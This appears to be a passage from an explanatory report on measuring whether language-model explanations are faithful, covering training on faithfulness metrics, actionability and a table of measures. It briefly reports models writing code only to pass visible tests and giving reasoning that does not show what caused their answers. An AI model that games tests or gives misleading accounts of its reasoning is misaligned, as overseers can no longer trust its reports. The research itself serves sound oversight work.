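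The four text-altering measures are early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. Training for one of them improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set and 51 of 72 on the other. Both results exceed the 36 expected if gains and losses were equally likely, but training still often failed to improve the other measure. Training for sensitivity to added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that these two goals conflict, since one rewards a model for reacting to changed reasoning and the other for staying steady. With only 12 cases, the split could also be due to chance.

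Training on a measure based on unlearning improved other measures more consistently. The unlearning measure is the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when the model unlearns them. This training improved the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons, but most gains were small. They averaged 0.013 for imitation training and 0.020 for preference training, on measures whose scores mostly run from −1 to 1.

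Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is valid, because nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check against. Several measures could therefore improve together without the explanations becoming more faithful. In one example, a model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health but played down the health benefits in its reasoning. After training, its reasoning included the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning fits the answer better and would convince more readers, but that does not mean it shows what caused the answer.

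Both studies support keeping at least one measure out of training. A supplier that trains its refund model to mention influential words should test the explanations with a different kind of measure, such as whether they help staff predict the model's decisions.

Jia and colleagues train models without rewarding a faithfulness score. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during weight updates, which encourages the model to pass information through its reasoning. They report that the trained models disclosed shortcuts more openly in their reasoning, such as writing code only to pass the visible tests. Their gradient measures also improved, but the change in disclosure is better evidence because some of the methods act on the same pathways that those measures track.

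### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models. The tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified: that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, and that each part of an input contributes independently. Sampling and sensitivity to wording undermine the first two. The shoes example violates the third, since a first order and a lost receipt have a far larger effect together than separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that artificial test inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit to pass the test.

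They also want researchers to judge *actionability*, or whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a model could translate a technical analysis into plain language, or set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. They suggest experiments that compare people with and without explanations on accuracy, time, workload and the number of harmful overrides. Their opinion paper reports no such experiment.

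They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. This is in tension with their recommendation to read a model's explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of its reasoning. Which view is right depends on the action. If the assistant recommends referring a request and gives a missing receipt as the reason, staff can check for the receipt, so the argument is useful whether or not it caused the recommendation. But if the team wants to restore the old approval rate, a good argument that names the wrong cause will lead it to undo the wrong change.

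The argument for still using imperfect tests is that researchers can measure many of their errors and reduce some of them, for instance by repeating runs and rewording prompts. Even a weak measure can be informative over many cases. For example, if one way of asking always produces more faithful explanations than another, and a measure ranks the two correctly in 60% of independent comparisons, the majority result over 25 comparisons would be right about 85% of the time.

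But if the measure is right only 40% of the time, the same majority would be wrong about 85% of the time. Collecting more data makes a biased measure more misleading, so the trial on known causes has to come first. The objections of Herrewijnen and colleagues are good reasons to run that trial and to distrust single results, but not to give up the tests.

Measuring actionability also requires cases with known causes. The refund team could prepare cases in which a colleague knows which change to undo, show the assistant's explanation to only half the staff, and count how many people in each half choose the right fix.

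The right measure depends on what the operator wants to know:

| Operator's question | Measure | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this change alter the behaviour? | Difference in rates in a controlled test | Nothing else differs between the versions | The edit alters something else as well |
| Does the explanation mention what mattered and leave out what didn't? | Phi-CCT | The test detects real mentions | A passing or meaningless mention counts |
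| Were the named facts enough for the decision? | Sufficiency | The model treats the shortened input normally | The model fills the gaps from its training |
| Did the decision need the named facts? | Comprehensiveness | No other facts can take their place | A second sufficient cause hides the effect |
| Do the importance scores predict the effect of edits? | Infidelity | The chosen edits are the relevant ones, and effects add up | Joint effects go unnoticed |
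| Did the answer depend on the reasoning text? | Early answering or filler tokens | Only the loss of the reasoning changes the answer | The model reacts to the odd input |
| Does the explanation help predict the next decision? | Normalised simulatability gain | The test cases and observers resemble the real ones | A false rule predicts well on ordinary cases |
| Do the operator and the system give the same reason? | Cohen's kappa, with raw agreement | Each gave a reason without seeing the other's | Both make the same mistake |
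| Does the explanation lead to a better repair? | Share of correct repairs with and without it | Somebody knows the right repair | Staff succeed for reasons unrelated to its truth |
| Can the measure recognise a faithful explanation? | Causal diagnosticity | The edit gave the model the intended reason | A failed edit or frequent ties distort the score |
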